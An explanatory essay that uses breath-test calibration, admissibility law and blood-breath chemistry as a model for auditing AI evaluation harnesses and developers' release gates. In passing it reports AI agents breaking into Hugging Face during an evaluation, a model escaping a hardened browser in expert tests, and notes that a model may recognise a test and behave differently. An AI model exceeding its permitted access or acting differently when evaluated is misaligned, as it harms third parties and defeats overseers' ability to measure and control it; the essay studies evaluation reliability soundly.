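# Breath-test calibration and validity in court as a model for auditing AI evaluation tools

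## How a breath test and an AI evaluation each lead to a decision

An evidential breath test, usually done at a police station, measures the alcohol in a driver's breath with a machine whose reading a court can use. Police have used these machines since the mid-twentieth century, and defence lawyers have disputed the readings for about as long. An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Software gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score. The companies that build the most capable models use these scores when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Judges and company executives must therefore both act on a number from a machine, usually without having watched the measurement.

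### From arrest to printout

Details vary between American states, but typically an officer stops a driver, notices signs of drinking and may take a first reading with a handheld screening device. That reading helps to justify an arrest, but in most states it does not prove the offence at trial. At the station, a trained operator watches the driver, commonly for fifteen minutes, to make sure the driver does not eat, drink, smoke or vomit. Alcohol left in the mouth would raise the reading, and it fades in about that time.

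The operator then starts the instrument, which draws in room air and measures it. This air blank should read zero, which shows that no alcohol from the room or the previous subject remains in the chamber. The instrument then runs a control test by measuring a sample of known alcohol concentration. In Minnesota, every instrument holds a cylinder of dry gas that provides this sample during each test, according to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *DataMaster updates* (2025). If the cylinder is labeled 0.080 and the instrument reads 0.079, the test continues. If the reading differs from the label by more than the permitted margin, often 0.005 or 0.01, the test stops.

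The driver now blows twice, with another air blank in between. Most station instruments shine infrared light through the breath and calculate the alcohol concentration from how much light the breath absorbs. The two results have to agree, commonly within 0.02. Suppose they are 0.094 and 0.089. Many states report the lower result and drop the third decimal, so the driver's result is reported as 0.08.

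That figure means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. A two-litre breath at this level carries about three quarters of a milligram of alcohol. Using 210 litres makes the breath figure match the older blood figure, measured in grams per 100 millilitres, under an assumed ratio between alcohol in blood and alcohol in breath.

A per se limit is an alcohol concentration at which driving is an offence whether or not the driver was visibly impaired. For most adult drivers it is 0.08 in every American state except Utah, which uses 0.05. For drivers of commercial vehicles it is 0.04. The limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, or about 0.074 in the American unit.

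In most states, when a result is at or above the limit, the licensing authority suspends the driver's licence, often before any trial, and a prosecutor charges the per se offence. Below the limit, the prosecutor can still charge the driver with impaired driving and use the reading alongside the officer's observations. In a contested case, a judge first decides whether the prosecution has shown enough about the instrument and the procedure for the reading to count as evidence.

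### From task set to score

An AI evaluation starts from a list of tasks. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests on the model that the company released as GPT-6 Astra. The list contained 20 serious security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and OpenAI measured how often the model could exploit them to run code of its choosing.

A program called the evaluation harness runs such a test. For each task, it typically sets up an isolated computer with the flawed software on it and sends the instructions to the model through a scaffold, the code that lets a model use tools. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold picks out the commands in that text, runs them and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a set limit. A grader then determines whether the attempt passed. For a browser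 attack, it might check whether the target machine ran code that only a successful attacker could have started. The harness logs the result along with the prompts, commands, outputs, errors and settings, then combines the results from all the tasks into a score.

Small choices in the harness can change that score. Suppose the model makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks and the grader passes 60 of the 100, giving a score of 60 per cent. If ten of the failures happened because the isolated computer crashed before the model could act, a harness that leaves those ten out will report 67 per cent from the same run. A reader who sees only the final table cannot tell which rule the harness applied.

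AI evaluation scores also lack a common unit. A breath-test result in grams per 210 litres means the same thing in any two police stations, but an evaluation score is the share of tasks passed on a particular list, with a particular scaffold, allowance and grader. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in older cards.

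Safety evaluations also differ from breath tests in their aim. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. They use a version that almost never refuses the test questions, with the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit the capability. A police programme that reports the lower of two breath readings is being cautious, because it gives the driver the benefit of the doubt, but an evaluator who reported the lower of two scores for a dangerous capability would risk understating the danger.

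The comparison with a breath instrument fits automated evaluations best, but many evaluations are not automated. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. The results of both depend on the participants' skill and even their mood.

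### How a score reaches a release decision

AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie evaluation results to what they do next. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) call these decision points "evaluation gates". An evaluation gate for release is a deployment gate, a rule that allows, delays or sets conditions on a model's release depending on the result.

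OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High and a Critical threshold for each in words. Before release, a model goes through automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores OpenAI fixed in advance as signs that the model may have reached a capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, and it weighs other evidence too, including how sound the evaluations were. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

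Astra put this process to work in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that evaluation results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, as OpenAI reported, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attacks, and in expert-led tests it had escaped a hardened browser and executed commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient. The release came on 3 September, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listing the protections. So the gate produced a delay and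 a set of conditions, and no refusal. (A two-week halt in some training that summer had a different cause: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation.)

The framework is in transition. In May OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised an approach that "extends beyond" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In version 2, dated April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Yet in the September announcement, OpenAI rates Astra on the version 2 thresholds and does not mention a new edition.

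Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies less on tests named in advance. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on a page updated on 2 December.

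Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report presents the evaluation results, the protections in place and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Releasing a significantly more capable model between reports requires a separate analysis. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The thresholds are again defined in words. For instance, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This difficulty had already arisen in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026)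 determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier research threshold but added that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic is also free to stop when the policy does not require it. At the end of November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

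Under the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, a score is one item of evidence for a group that makes the judgement. This differs from a per se limit, where a reading of 0.08 is enough to complete the offence. The frameworks are probably closer to the ordinary impairment charge, where a reading counts alongside what the officer saw. Breath testing also divides responsibility among institutions: a legislature sets the alcohol limit, the police run the test and a court rules on the result. By contrast, an AI developer writes its own threshold, usually runs much of the testing itself and decides what the result means, with outside reviewers in some cases.

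### Four questions about one number

People who argue over a breath reading or a benchmark score often treat four questions as one, though each needs its own evidence: whether the instrument is accurate, whether the tester used it properly, whether the number means what people claim, and whether the limit is set at the right level.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in Scientific American's *Ensuring Measurement Devices Are Accurate Is Tedious but Crucial*, describes calibration as making sure that an instrument works accurately, usually by testing it against a known standard. Instruments drift, so calibration has to be repeated. The standard also needs a documented link to a recognised authority, which metrologists call traceability. A comparable check for a harness would be to test whether the grader passes attempts that people know to be correct and fails those they know to be wrong.

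An accurate instrument can still produce a doubtful result if it is set up incorrectly. In September 2025 the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension learned that dry gas cylinders had been installed incorrectly in breath instruments. By 6 November it had listed 455 potentially affected cases across nine police agencies and counties. Such a mistake does not necessarily change a driver's reading, but it undermines the control used to check that reading, which was enough to put the test data in question. OpenAI had a milder problem with Astra. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. The error mattered little because HealthBench does not measure any of the three capabilities that can hold up a release, but the same error in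 a cybersecurity evaluation could have mattered a great deal.

Validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it, can fail even when the instrument and the operator make no errors. A driver may take a breath test an hour after leaving the road, but the court needs to know the driver's alcohol level while driving. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench raises a similar problem because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions might have been in the model's training data. If they were, the score would overstate what the model could do with an unfamiliar flaw, even if the grader counted every pass correctly. OpenAI therefore built the set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra again did much better than its predecessor. A wider gap between measurement and conclusion remains because, as CSET points out, many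 safety metrics are proxies; evaluators do not carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps.

Where to set the limit is a policy question. A reading of 0.06 from a properly working instrument is over the limit in Utah and under it in Nevada, and a calibration certificate can't establish which state chose the better limit. Similarly, OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Even a flawless evaluation harness would not settle how many systems count as "many" or how much danger justifies holding a model back.

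### Parts that may correspond

No published work seems to compare breath testing and AI evaluation at length. The pairs below are hypotheses inferred from one field to the other, and any of them could be wrong.

| Breath testing | AI evaluation | Hypothesis | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gas | Known-answer task | A sample of known value exposes a faulty instrument | The gas has a measured concentration; no model has a measured capability that could serve as a standard |
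| Operator | Evaluation engineer | Training and a written procedure prevent misuse | An engineer can rewrite the harness between runs; an operator cannot rebuild the instrument |
| Maintenance log | Run log | Records let an outsider find errors later | A run log covers one test; a maintenance log covers the history of a machine |
| Driver | Model | The subject has a property that the test can read | A model may recognise the test and behave differently |

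The first pair looks the most useful for an audit, but the AI check covers less of its system than the breath check does. In a breath instrument, the reference gas enters the same chamber and meets the same detector as the driver's breath. An engineer who feeds a worked solution into a harness checks the task environment and the grader, but the solution never passes through the scaffold. If the scaffold cuts long commands short, for example, the worked solution will pass every time while the model's real attempts fail, and the score will understate the model's capability.

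## What must be shown before a result counts

A passed control test helps a prosecutor only if somebody can prove it happened. Lawyers call this preliminary proof a foundation. It covers the design of the instrument, the individual machine, its operator and how the operator ran the test. AI developers don't have to prove a comparable list of facts before a score may influence a release, though regulators have started to write parts of one.

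### From an approved design to a single machine

Approval starts with the instrument's design. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration keeps a Conforming Products List of breath instruments that meet its specifications. A manufacturer submits a device, and a federal laboratory tests it on samples of known alcohol concentration and checks whether heat, vibration or acetone, which some people have in their breath, distorts the readings. States choose their own instruments, often from this list, but the list does not determine what a state court will accept.

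The International Organization of Legal Metrology, an intergovernmental body that drafts model regulations for measuring instruments, sets out similar requirements in its recommendation R 126. The recommendation separates approval of a type from verification of each unit, because a sample device can pass in the laboratory while the one at the police station is faulty. It also allows a larger error once an instrument is in use. Near the American limit of 0.08, a new instrument may be off by 0.02 milligrams per litre of breath and one in service by 0.03, or about 0.004 and 0.006 in the American unit.

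Florida's breath-testing rules, Chapter 11D-8 of the state's administrative code, cover everything from the instrument's design to the individual test. The state amended them, effective 1 July 2026, as it began to move from the Intoxilyzer 8000 instrument to the newer 9000. The amendments cover inspection, registration, access to the instruments, observation periods, operating procedures and records, according to a guide by the defence firm Musca Law, *Florida DUI Defense Lawyer Explains Breath-Test Inspection, Calibration, And Reliability Problems*. The 9000 has its own operating form, which another defence firm's page, *Florida’s Intoxilyzer 9000*, dates to September 2025, with effect from July 2026. In a summary of amendments from 2025, the Florida Department of Law Enforcement also mentions new approvals for reference solutions and for the source of dry gas.

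At the end of 2024, the Florida Administrative Code's *Approval of Breath Test Methods and Instruments* allowed one method, infrared spectroscopy, and two models, the 8000 and the 9000, running software that the department had evaluated. Department inspectors registered and maintained the instruments. Under the same code's *Agency Inspection of Breath Test Instruments*, a local inspector checked each one at least once a calendar month. Operators and inspectors who let their permits expire had to pass the basic course again before they could resume work.

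An AI developer could register harnesses the same way, giving each installed copy an identity, recording the versions of its grader and scaffold, and tying every score to that record. A reader could then see that the grader had changed between two runs that a chart presents as comparable. Approval transfers less well because engineers may change a harness every week, while a police force may run the same instrument software for years. If each change cancelled the approval, evaluators would either put off fixing bugs or treat approval as a formality. Approving a benchmark also would not have prevented OpenAI's HealthBench error, which came from the configuration of particular runs.

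### One missing fact

The general question of scientific reliability is whether a kind of instrument can measure breath alcohol at all. American courts used to ask mainly whether experts in the field accepted a method, a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges and many state judges have also considered factors such as testing and error rates. Legislatures have largely settled the general question for breath tests by writing them into statute, so the remaining question in most cases is whether a particular machine measured a particular driver properly.

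The Washington case of Charles Baker depended on that second question. In September 1958 Baker's car hit and killed a state patrol officer who was directing traffic. Two officers watched Baker afterwards and neither could form an opinion about his sobriety, but a Breathalyzer gave a blood alcohol reading of 0.185 per cent. A jury convicted him of negligent homicide.

In *State v. Baker* (1960), Baker did not dispute breath testing in general but argued on appeal that the state had to prove that the machine was working, that its chemicals were right, that he'd had nothing in his mouth and no food or drink for fifteen minutes beforehand, and that a qualified operator ran the test properly. Justice Donworth, writing for the court, adopted his list because the state's own experts had testified that a result was "wholly unreliable" without those facts.

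The court was fairly lenient about how the machine had been tested. The lieutenant in charge of the programme had checked its temperatures with its built-in thermometer, and the only comparison with a calibrated thermometer dated from when the machine was new. The court accepted this, noting that a temperature error could only lower the reading. The chemicals came in sealed glass ampoules, and testing an ampoule destroyed it, so the lieutenant had tested at least six from every batch. The court accepted this too.

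The state failed to prove that Baker had nothing in his mouth when he took the test. The officer admitted he hadn't looked inside it. There was evidence that Baker had a tooth packed with alcohol-based drops and had swallowed cough medicine that was about 45 per cent alcohol. By the state's timings, the police might have watched him for only fourteen minutes. The court ordered a new trial because nobody could tell whether the jury had convicted Baker for reckless driving or for drinking.

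The state could not use the 0.185 result because it had not proved one fact on which the result depended, even though nobody had shown that the result was wrong. A deployment gate could likewise require the evaluation team to show that the task environment worked before its score counted, rather than require a critic to show that it had failed. The treatment of the ampoules also suggests that reviewers who cannot read every transcript of a large evaluation could read a random sample from every batch. This would probably catch a fault that affects many attempts but miss one that affects a few.

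### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Washington's legislature turned the case law into a statute in 2004. In *State v. Sliger*, Justice Madsen (2026) lists the eight facts the prosecution must support with evidence. The counterparts in the right-hand column are inferences, and no regulator has adopted them as a set.

| Fact about the breath test | Fault it guards against | Possible counterpart in an AI evaluation |
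|---|---|---|
| The state toxicologist authorised the operator | An untrained person runs the test | No licensing body exists; a developer could train and name its testers |
| The driver did not vomit, eat, drink or smoke for at least 15 minutes | Alcohol in the mouth raises the reading | Each attempt starts on a clean machine |
| The driver's mouth held no foreign substance when the 15 minutes began | Something in the mouth holds alcohol there | The model cannot find an answer key among the task files |
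| Any liquid reference solution was within 0.3 degrees of 34°C | The control sample gives off the wrong amount of alcohol | The known-answer task is itself intact |
| The internal standard check returned "verified" | The instrument has a fault that its own check can detect | The harness passes its own self-tests |
| Two breath samples fell within 10 per cent of their mean | Mouth alcohol distorts one of the samples | Repeated runs give similar scores |
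| The external control sample read between 0.072 and 0.088 | The instrument reads too high or too low | The grader passes correct solutions and fails wrong ones |
| Every blank read zero | Alcohol remains from the room or the last driver | An attempt that does nothing scores zero |

The blank is probably the easiest of these checks to copy. If a program that takes no action passes some tasks, the grader is rewarding the starting state of the environment. Agreement between samples is a weaker guide. A driver's alcohol level barely changes between two breaths, but a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anything broke.

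The state needs only prima facie evidence of each required fact, meaning enough to support a reasonable inference that the fact is true, and the judge must assume that the prosecution's evidence is truthful. If the state meets this burden, the reading is admissible. Any other complaint about the instrument or its upkeep goes to weight, meaning that the jury may hear it and trust the reading less. The legislature wanted fewer delays from disputes over components and maintenance. The court had already declined to add to the list of required facts in *State v. Peterson* (1984), when it refused to make the state prove that someone had checked the machine after the test as well as before.

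Admissibility depends on a short checklist, and all other concerns affect a result's weight. OpenAI's framework treats the soundness of an evaluation as a matter of weight. An admissibility checklist would set out the faults that exclude a score, however persuasive the rest of the evidence.

### A broken rule and a possibly sound reading

How strict a checklist is depends on what happens when someone misses an item, and the Washington Supreme Court divided over this question in *Sliger*. After a fatal collision in 2020, a deputy told John Sliger to spit out a lump of chewing tobacco. At the jail, Sliger said his mouth was empty. The deputy saw tiny strands of tobacco between his teeth, wrote that down and ran the test anyway, although the statute rules out "any foreign substances" in the mouth.

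Madsen read those words as covering only substances that could affect the result. A breath-test technician had testified that a few strands of tobacco would not affect it, and that was enough to admit the reading, although the state must bring an expert whenever the presence of a foreign substance is debatable. Justice González agreed with the outcome but thought the driver's denial was enough without an expert. Justice Mungia dissented, arguing that the legislature had drawn a bright line so that admission would not depend on an officer's guess about how much tobacco was too much. The patrol's training manual also told officers to have tobacco chewers rinse their mouths if necessary.

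Mungia's reading would discard some accurate results over trivial lapses, while Madsen's would lead to arguments about every lapse. Mungia's bright-line rule looks better for AI evaluations, at least for faults that testers can list in advance, because the person arguing that a deviation from the protocol made no difference will often work for the company that wants to release the model.

The case of Austin Keller shows how a strict rule can lead a court to exclude a result that an alleged fault did not change. Washington's regulations required rounding the average of four results to four decimal places before checking that the samples agreed. The Dräger instrument cut off the extra digits instead. In the Kitsap County District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022), a four-judge panel excluded Keller's reading and all other Dräger printouts in its cases. Yet Keller's results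 were 0.117, 0.117, 0.116 and 0.116, which average exactly 0.1165, so rounding and cutting off give the same answer. The state Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2024, holding that the instrument did not have to do the arithmetic.

Florida's standard is less strict. Musca Law explains that testing there must comply "substantially" with approved methods, so a technical error does not always get a result excluded.

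### Who must testify

A prosecutor who can prove every item on the checklist must still decide which witnesses to call. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under this right, courts since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) have generally excluded an absent person's "testimonial" statements unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine them. Testimonial statements are roughly those made to provide evidence for a prosecution.

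In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant was entitled to question them. But Justice Scalia added in a footnote that the prosecution need not call everyone whose testimony bears on the accuracy of a testing device, and that documents from regular equipment maintenance "may well qualify as nontestimonial records".

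*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a drink-driver's blood test. The analyst was on unpaid leave, so the state called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but hadn't watched the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this because it reasoned that the analyst had merely copied a number from a machine. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed and that he had followed the procedure, and the colleague could not vouch for either.

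In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the substitute expert gave his own opinion but based it on an absent analyst's records. The Court held that he had in effect presented those records to the jury as true, because his opinion was worthless if they were false. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the records were testimonial. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on a testimonial report at all, with most apparently saying no.

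Breath tests are less of a problem here than blood tests because the officer who ran the test can usually testify. The calibration certificate is harder, because a technician may have signed it months before the arrest. Most courts have followed Scalia's footnote. The highest courts of Massachusetts, in *Commonwealth v. Zeininger* (2011), and New York, in *People v. Pealer* (2013), admitted such records without the technician's testimony because the technician had been maintaining a machine, not building a case against a particular driver. *Smith* does not overturn that reasoning. Justice Kagan acknowledged there that laboratories make some records mainly for accreditation or quality control.

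Routine records deserve more trust when people make them before they know whose case they will affect, so a log that the harness writes automatically during a run is better evidence than an account that staff compile for a release announcement. An audit could also borrow from *Bullcoming* the idea that someone who was there should answer questions. An engineer could explain why the team restarted a run or dropped ten attempts, which the log may not record. If nobody watched the run, as in a large automated evaluation, the engineer could vouch only for the settings.

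### What a release decision requires

Public rules for AI evaluation so far resemble the general headings of *Baker* more than the numerical limits of the 2004 statute. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity (the method is sound), external validity (the results hold outside the test setting) and reproducibility (another team can repeat the results). They also commit to using qualified testers and making a serious effort to draw out the model's full capability.

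Model providers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These requirements are a foundation, covering the operator, the procedure and the records, but they set no numerical pass range like the 0.072 to 0.088 used for a breath-test control. A regulator therefore has to form an opinion about whether an evaluation was rigorous, while a judge can see from the printout whether a control test passed.

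California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and use the assessments in deciding whether to deploy. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no test that an evaluation must pass before a company relies on it, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak evaluation.

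The most detailed list of questions comes from proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which isn't in force. Expert witnesses must show that their methods are reliable, but a party might avoid this requirement by offering a machine's output without an expert. The original proposal tried to close that gap and covered "machine-generated" evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments, after which the committee narrowed its draft to artificial intelligence.

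Under the redraft, the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and that reliable methods produced it and were reliably applied. This would ordinarily take an expert, though Furman allows that convincing validation tests might exceptionally be enough. The other side would have to receive notice in time to respond. In a draft note, the committee suggests that judges ask:

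- whether the inputs, including training data, suit the case at hand
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how it works

The rule would apply to AI output in federal court, not to a company's release decision, but a release committee could ask its own evaluation team nearly all of these questions. The question about similar circumstances would be especially useful, because the answer would show whether a test's scaffold was much weaker than an attacker's tools.

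Proposed FRE 707 is unlikely to be adopted soon. The advisory committee declined to recommend it in May 2026, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

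In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so that a witness could not repeat what a chatbot concluded unless the hearsay framework allowed it. Furman doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the framework already separates statements worth admitting from the rest. A release committee has the same problem with AI evaluations, because it can question the engineers, but questioning a grading model is no substitute for testing it.

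### Whether the missing piece is an opponent

Arguably the largest difference between the two fields is that breath testing has an opposing party. A driver facing conviction has a motive to challenge the reading and a right to do so before a judge. An outsider who distrusts an AI score may have a motive to challenge it but usually has no right to see the logs, let alone to have the score set aside.

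*Baker* supports the argument. The defendant proposed the four requirements, and the court adopted them over the state's objection to his appeal. If no one had wanted the reading excluded, the police would have had little reason to propose requirements that could defeat their own evidence.

Drivers in court challenge breath-test readings that are too high, but have no reason to challenge ones that are too low. AI developers have a similar motive. A high score for a dangerous capability can delay a release, so the developer has a commercial reason to look for mistakes in it, and much less reason to look for mistakes in a low score. AI evaluation therefore lacks an opponent who would argue that a low score is wrong.

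Regulators could fill part of this role. The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself, and California's attorney general can sue over misleading statements. But neither loses anything directly when a particular score is wrong, and a lawsuit would normally come after the model was released.

The Keller litigation, however, suggests that opponents are much better at using a known fault than at finding a hidden one. According to the Kitsap County District Court, the state toxicologist knew for more than a decade that the Dräger instrument did not follow the rounding rule. The instrument produced tens of thousands of printouts in that time. Many of the drivers tested had the motive and the right to object, yet no one outside the toxicologist's office knew of the discrepancy until prosecutors learned of it in June 2021. Most drink-driving defendants plead guilty, and those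 who fight a reading may not have access to the source code. Keller moved to exclude his result within six months of the fault becoming public.

An opponent also needs an independent judge to hear the objection. Baker could win because one minute was possibly missing, since the experts had fixed the period at fifteen minutes and an independent court could order a new trial. Someone challenging an AI score would have no such number to cite and would be addressing the executives who want a decision. On this evidence, the lack of an independent judge with a fixed list of requirements is at least as large a difference between the two settings as the lack of an opponent.

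A developer could create a limited version of the role by paying an outside team to find errors in low scores and giving it the logs. The team would have the motive and the access, but would depend on the developer for both. Timing would matter too. OpenAI published Astra's system card when it released the model, too late for an objection to affect the initial release. The notice requirement in the draft of Rule 707 suggests giving the other side the evidence earlier, while it still has time to respond.

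## What the number stands for

A prosecutor who proves every item on Washington's list has shown that the instrument worked, but the jury still needs to know what the reading means. A breath instrument detects a loss of light or an electric current and calculates the alcohol in the breath from that. Inferring blood alcohol from breath alcohol requires a further assumption, and inferring bad driving from blood alcohol requires another.

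### How the instrument measures alcohol

Infrared instruments work because every kind of molecule absorbs light at particular wavelengths, which depend on the bonds between its atoms. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, absorbs infrared light at wavelengths including 3.4 and 9.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A source shines infrared light through a heated chamber holding the driver's breath. A filter lets through only a wavelength that ethanol absorbs, and a detector turns the remaining light into an electrical signal. More alcohol in the chamber absorbs more of the light, which weakens the signal.

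The Beer-Lambert law converts the lost light into a concentration:

log(I₀ / I) = a × L × c

I₀ is the light that reaches the detector when the chamber holds clean air, and I is the light that reaches it when the chamber holds breath. L is the distance the light travels through the sample, a is a constant for how strongly ethanol absorbs that wavelength, and c is the ethanol concentration. Because a and L stay the same from one test to the next, the logarithm is proportional to the alcohol concentration. The amount of light absorbed rises slightly less than proportionally. If some amount of alcohol absorbs 2 per cent of the light, twice as much absorbs 3.96 per cent, because the second half acts only on the 98 per cent that is left. Technicians don't need to know a and L separately, because they can adjust the instrument until it gives the right answer for a sample of known concentration.

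Other substances absorb infrared light too. Acetone, which an untreated diabetic may breathe out, absorbs near 3.4 microns but very little near 9. The Intoxilyzer 9000 therefore measures at several wavelengths around 9 microns, according to the Montana Department of Justice's operator manual (2022). Ethanol absorbs at these wavelengths in fixed proportions. If another substance, such as methanol, changes these proportions, the instrument stops the test.

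A fuel cell relies on a chemical reaction instead. It is a porous disc, soaked in acid and coated on both sides with very fine platinum. Alcohol that touches the platinum oxidises and releases electrons, which flow through a wire as a current. More alcohol produces more current. Fuel cells are small and use little power, so they suit handheld screening devices, though some station instruments use them too. According to the National District Attorneys Association's *Breath Testing for Prosecutors* (2025), a fuel cell does not react to acetone but may react to other alcohols, such as rubbing alcohol.

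Some instruments combine the two methods. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's draft *Virginia Intox EC/IR II Operator Manual* (2025) describes the state's instrument, in which an infrared sensor monitors the breath to determine when to pass a sample to the fuel cell, which then measures the alcohol. An instrument can also measure the alcohol both ways and reject the test if the results differ significantly. This helps catch errors because a substance that distorts one method may not distort the other. An AI evaluator could likewise grade the same attempts in two unrelated ways, for instance with a program that inspects the target computer and a person who reads the transcript.

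### From breath to blood

Lawmakers first set alcohol limits for blood, so the police needed a way to convert a breath reading into a blood level. The conversion relies on Henry's law. In a closed container at a fixed temperature, the concentration of alcohol in the air is proportional to its concentration in the liquid. In the lungs, the liquid is blood and the air is in the alveoli, the tiny sacs where gases pass between the two. If the police know the ratio, they can calculate the concentration in the blood from a measurement of the air.

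American law settled on a proportion of 2,100 to 1, which means that one millilitre of blood contains as much alcohol as 2,100 millilitres of breath, and a hundred millilitres as much as 210 litres. But 2,100 is an assumption about people in general. If a driver's true ratio is r, a hundred millilitres of that driver's blood matches r/10 litres of breath, and so:

blood value = breath value × (r / 2100)

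For a reading of 0.080 and a ratio of 1,800, the blood value is 0.080 × 1800/2100, or 0.069, so the driver is over the breath limit even though their blood level is under 0.08. At a ratio of 2,400, the same reading corresponds to a blood value of 0.091. The table also shows the breath reading that a driver with a blood level of exactly 0.080 would produce.

| True ratio | Blood level behind a breath reading of 0.080 | Breath reading from a blood level of 0.080 |
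|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| 2,000 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 2,100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2,400 | 0.091 | 0.070 |

Blood–breath alcohol ratios vary because breath changes on its way out of the lungs. It cools from about 37°C in the alveoli to about 34.5°C at the mouth and exchanges alcohol with the moist lining of the airways. Jones and Cowan (2020), in *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol and its importance*, calculate that the cooling alone could lower the breath's alcohol concentration by 16 per cent. Breathing fast before the test lowers the reading, and breathing too little raises it. A longer blow also raises it, because the air from deepest in the lungs comes out last.

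While a drinker is still absorbing alcohol, the arteries carry more of it than the veins. Breath alcohol reflects the level in the arteries, but nurses take blood from a vein, so during this period a breath reading can exceed the result of a blood test.

### How much the ratio varies

Jones and Cowan analysed an experiment on 100 employees of the Texas Department of Public Safety, 85 of them men. Each drank whiskey in three portions over about half an hour. The researchers tested their breath every 15 minutes until two results in a row showed the level falling, then took two long breath samples and immediately drew blood. The average ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol was 2,382, with a standard deviation of 119. It did not differ significantly between men and women or between the three ethnic groups, but it was lower in people with warmer bodies or warmer breath.

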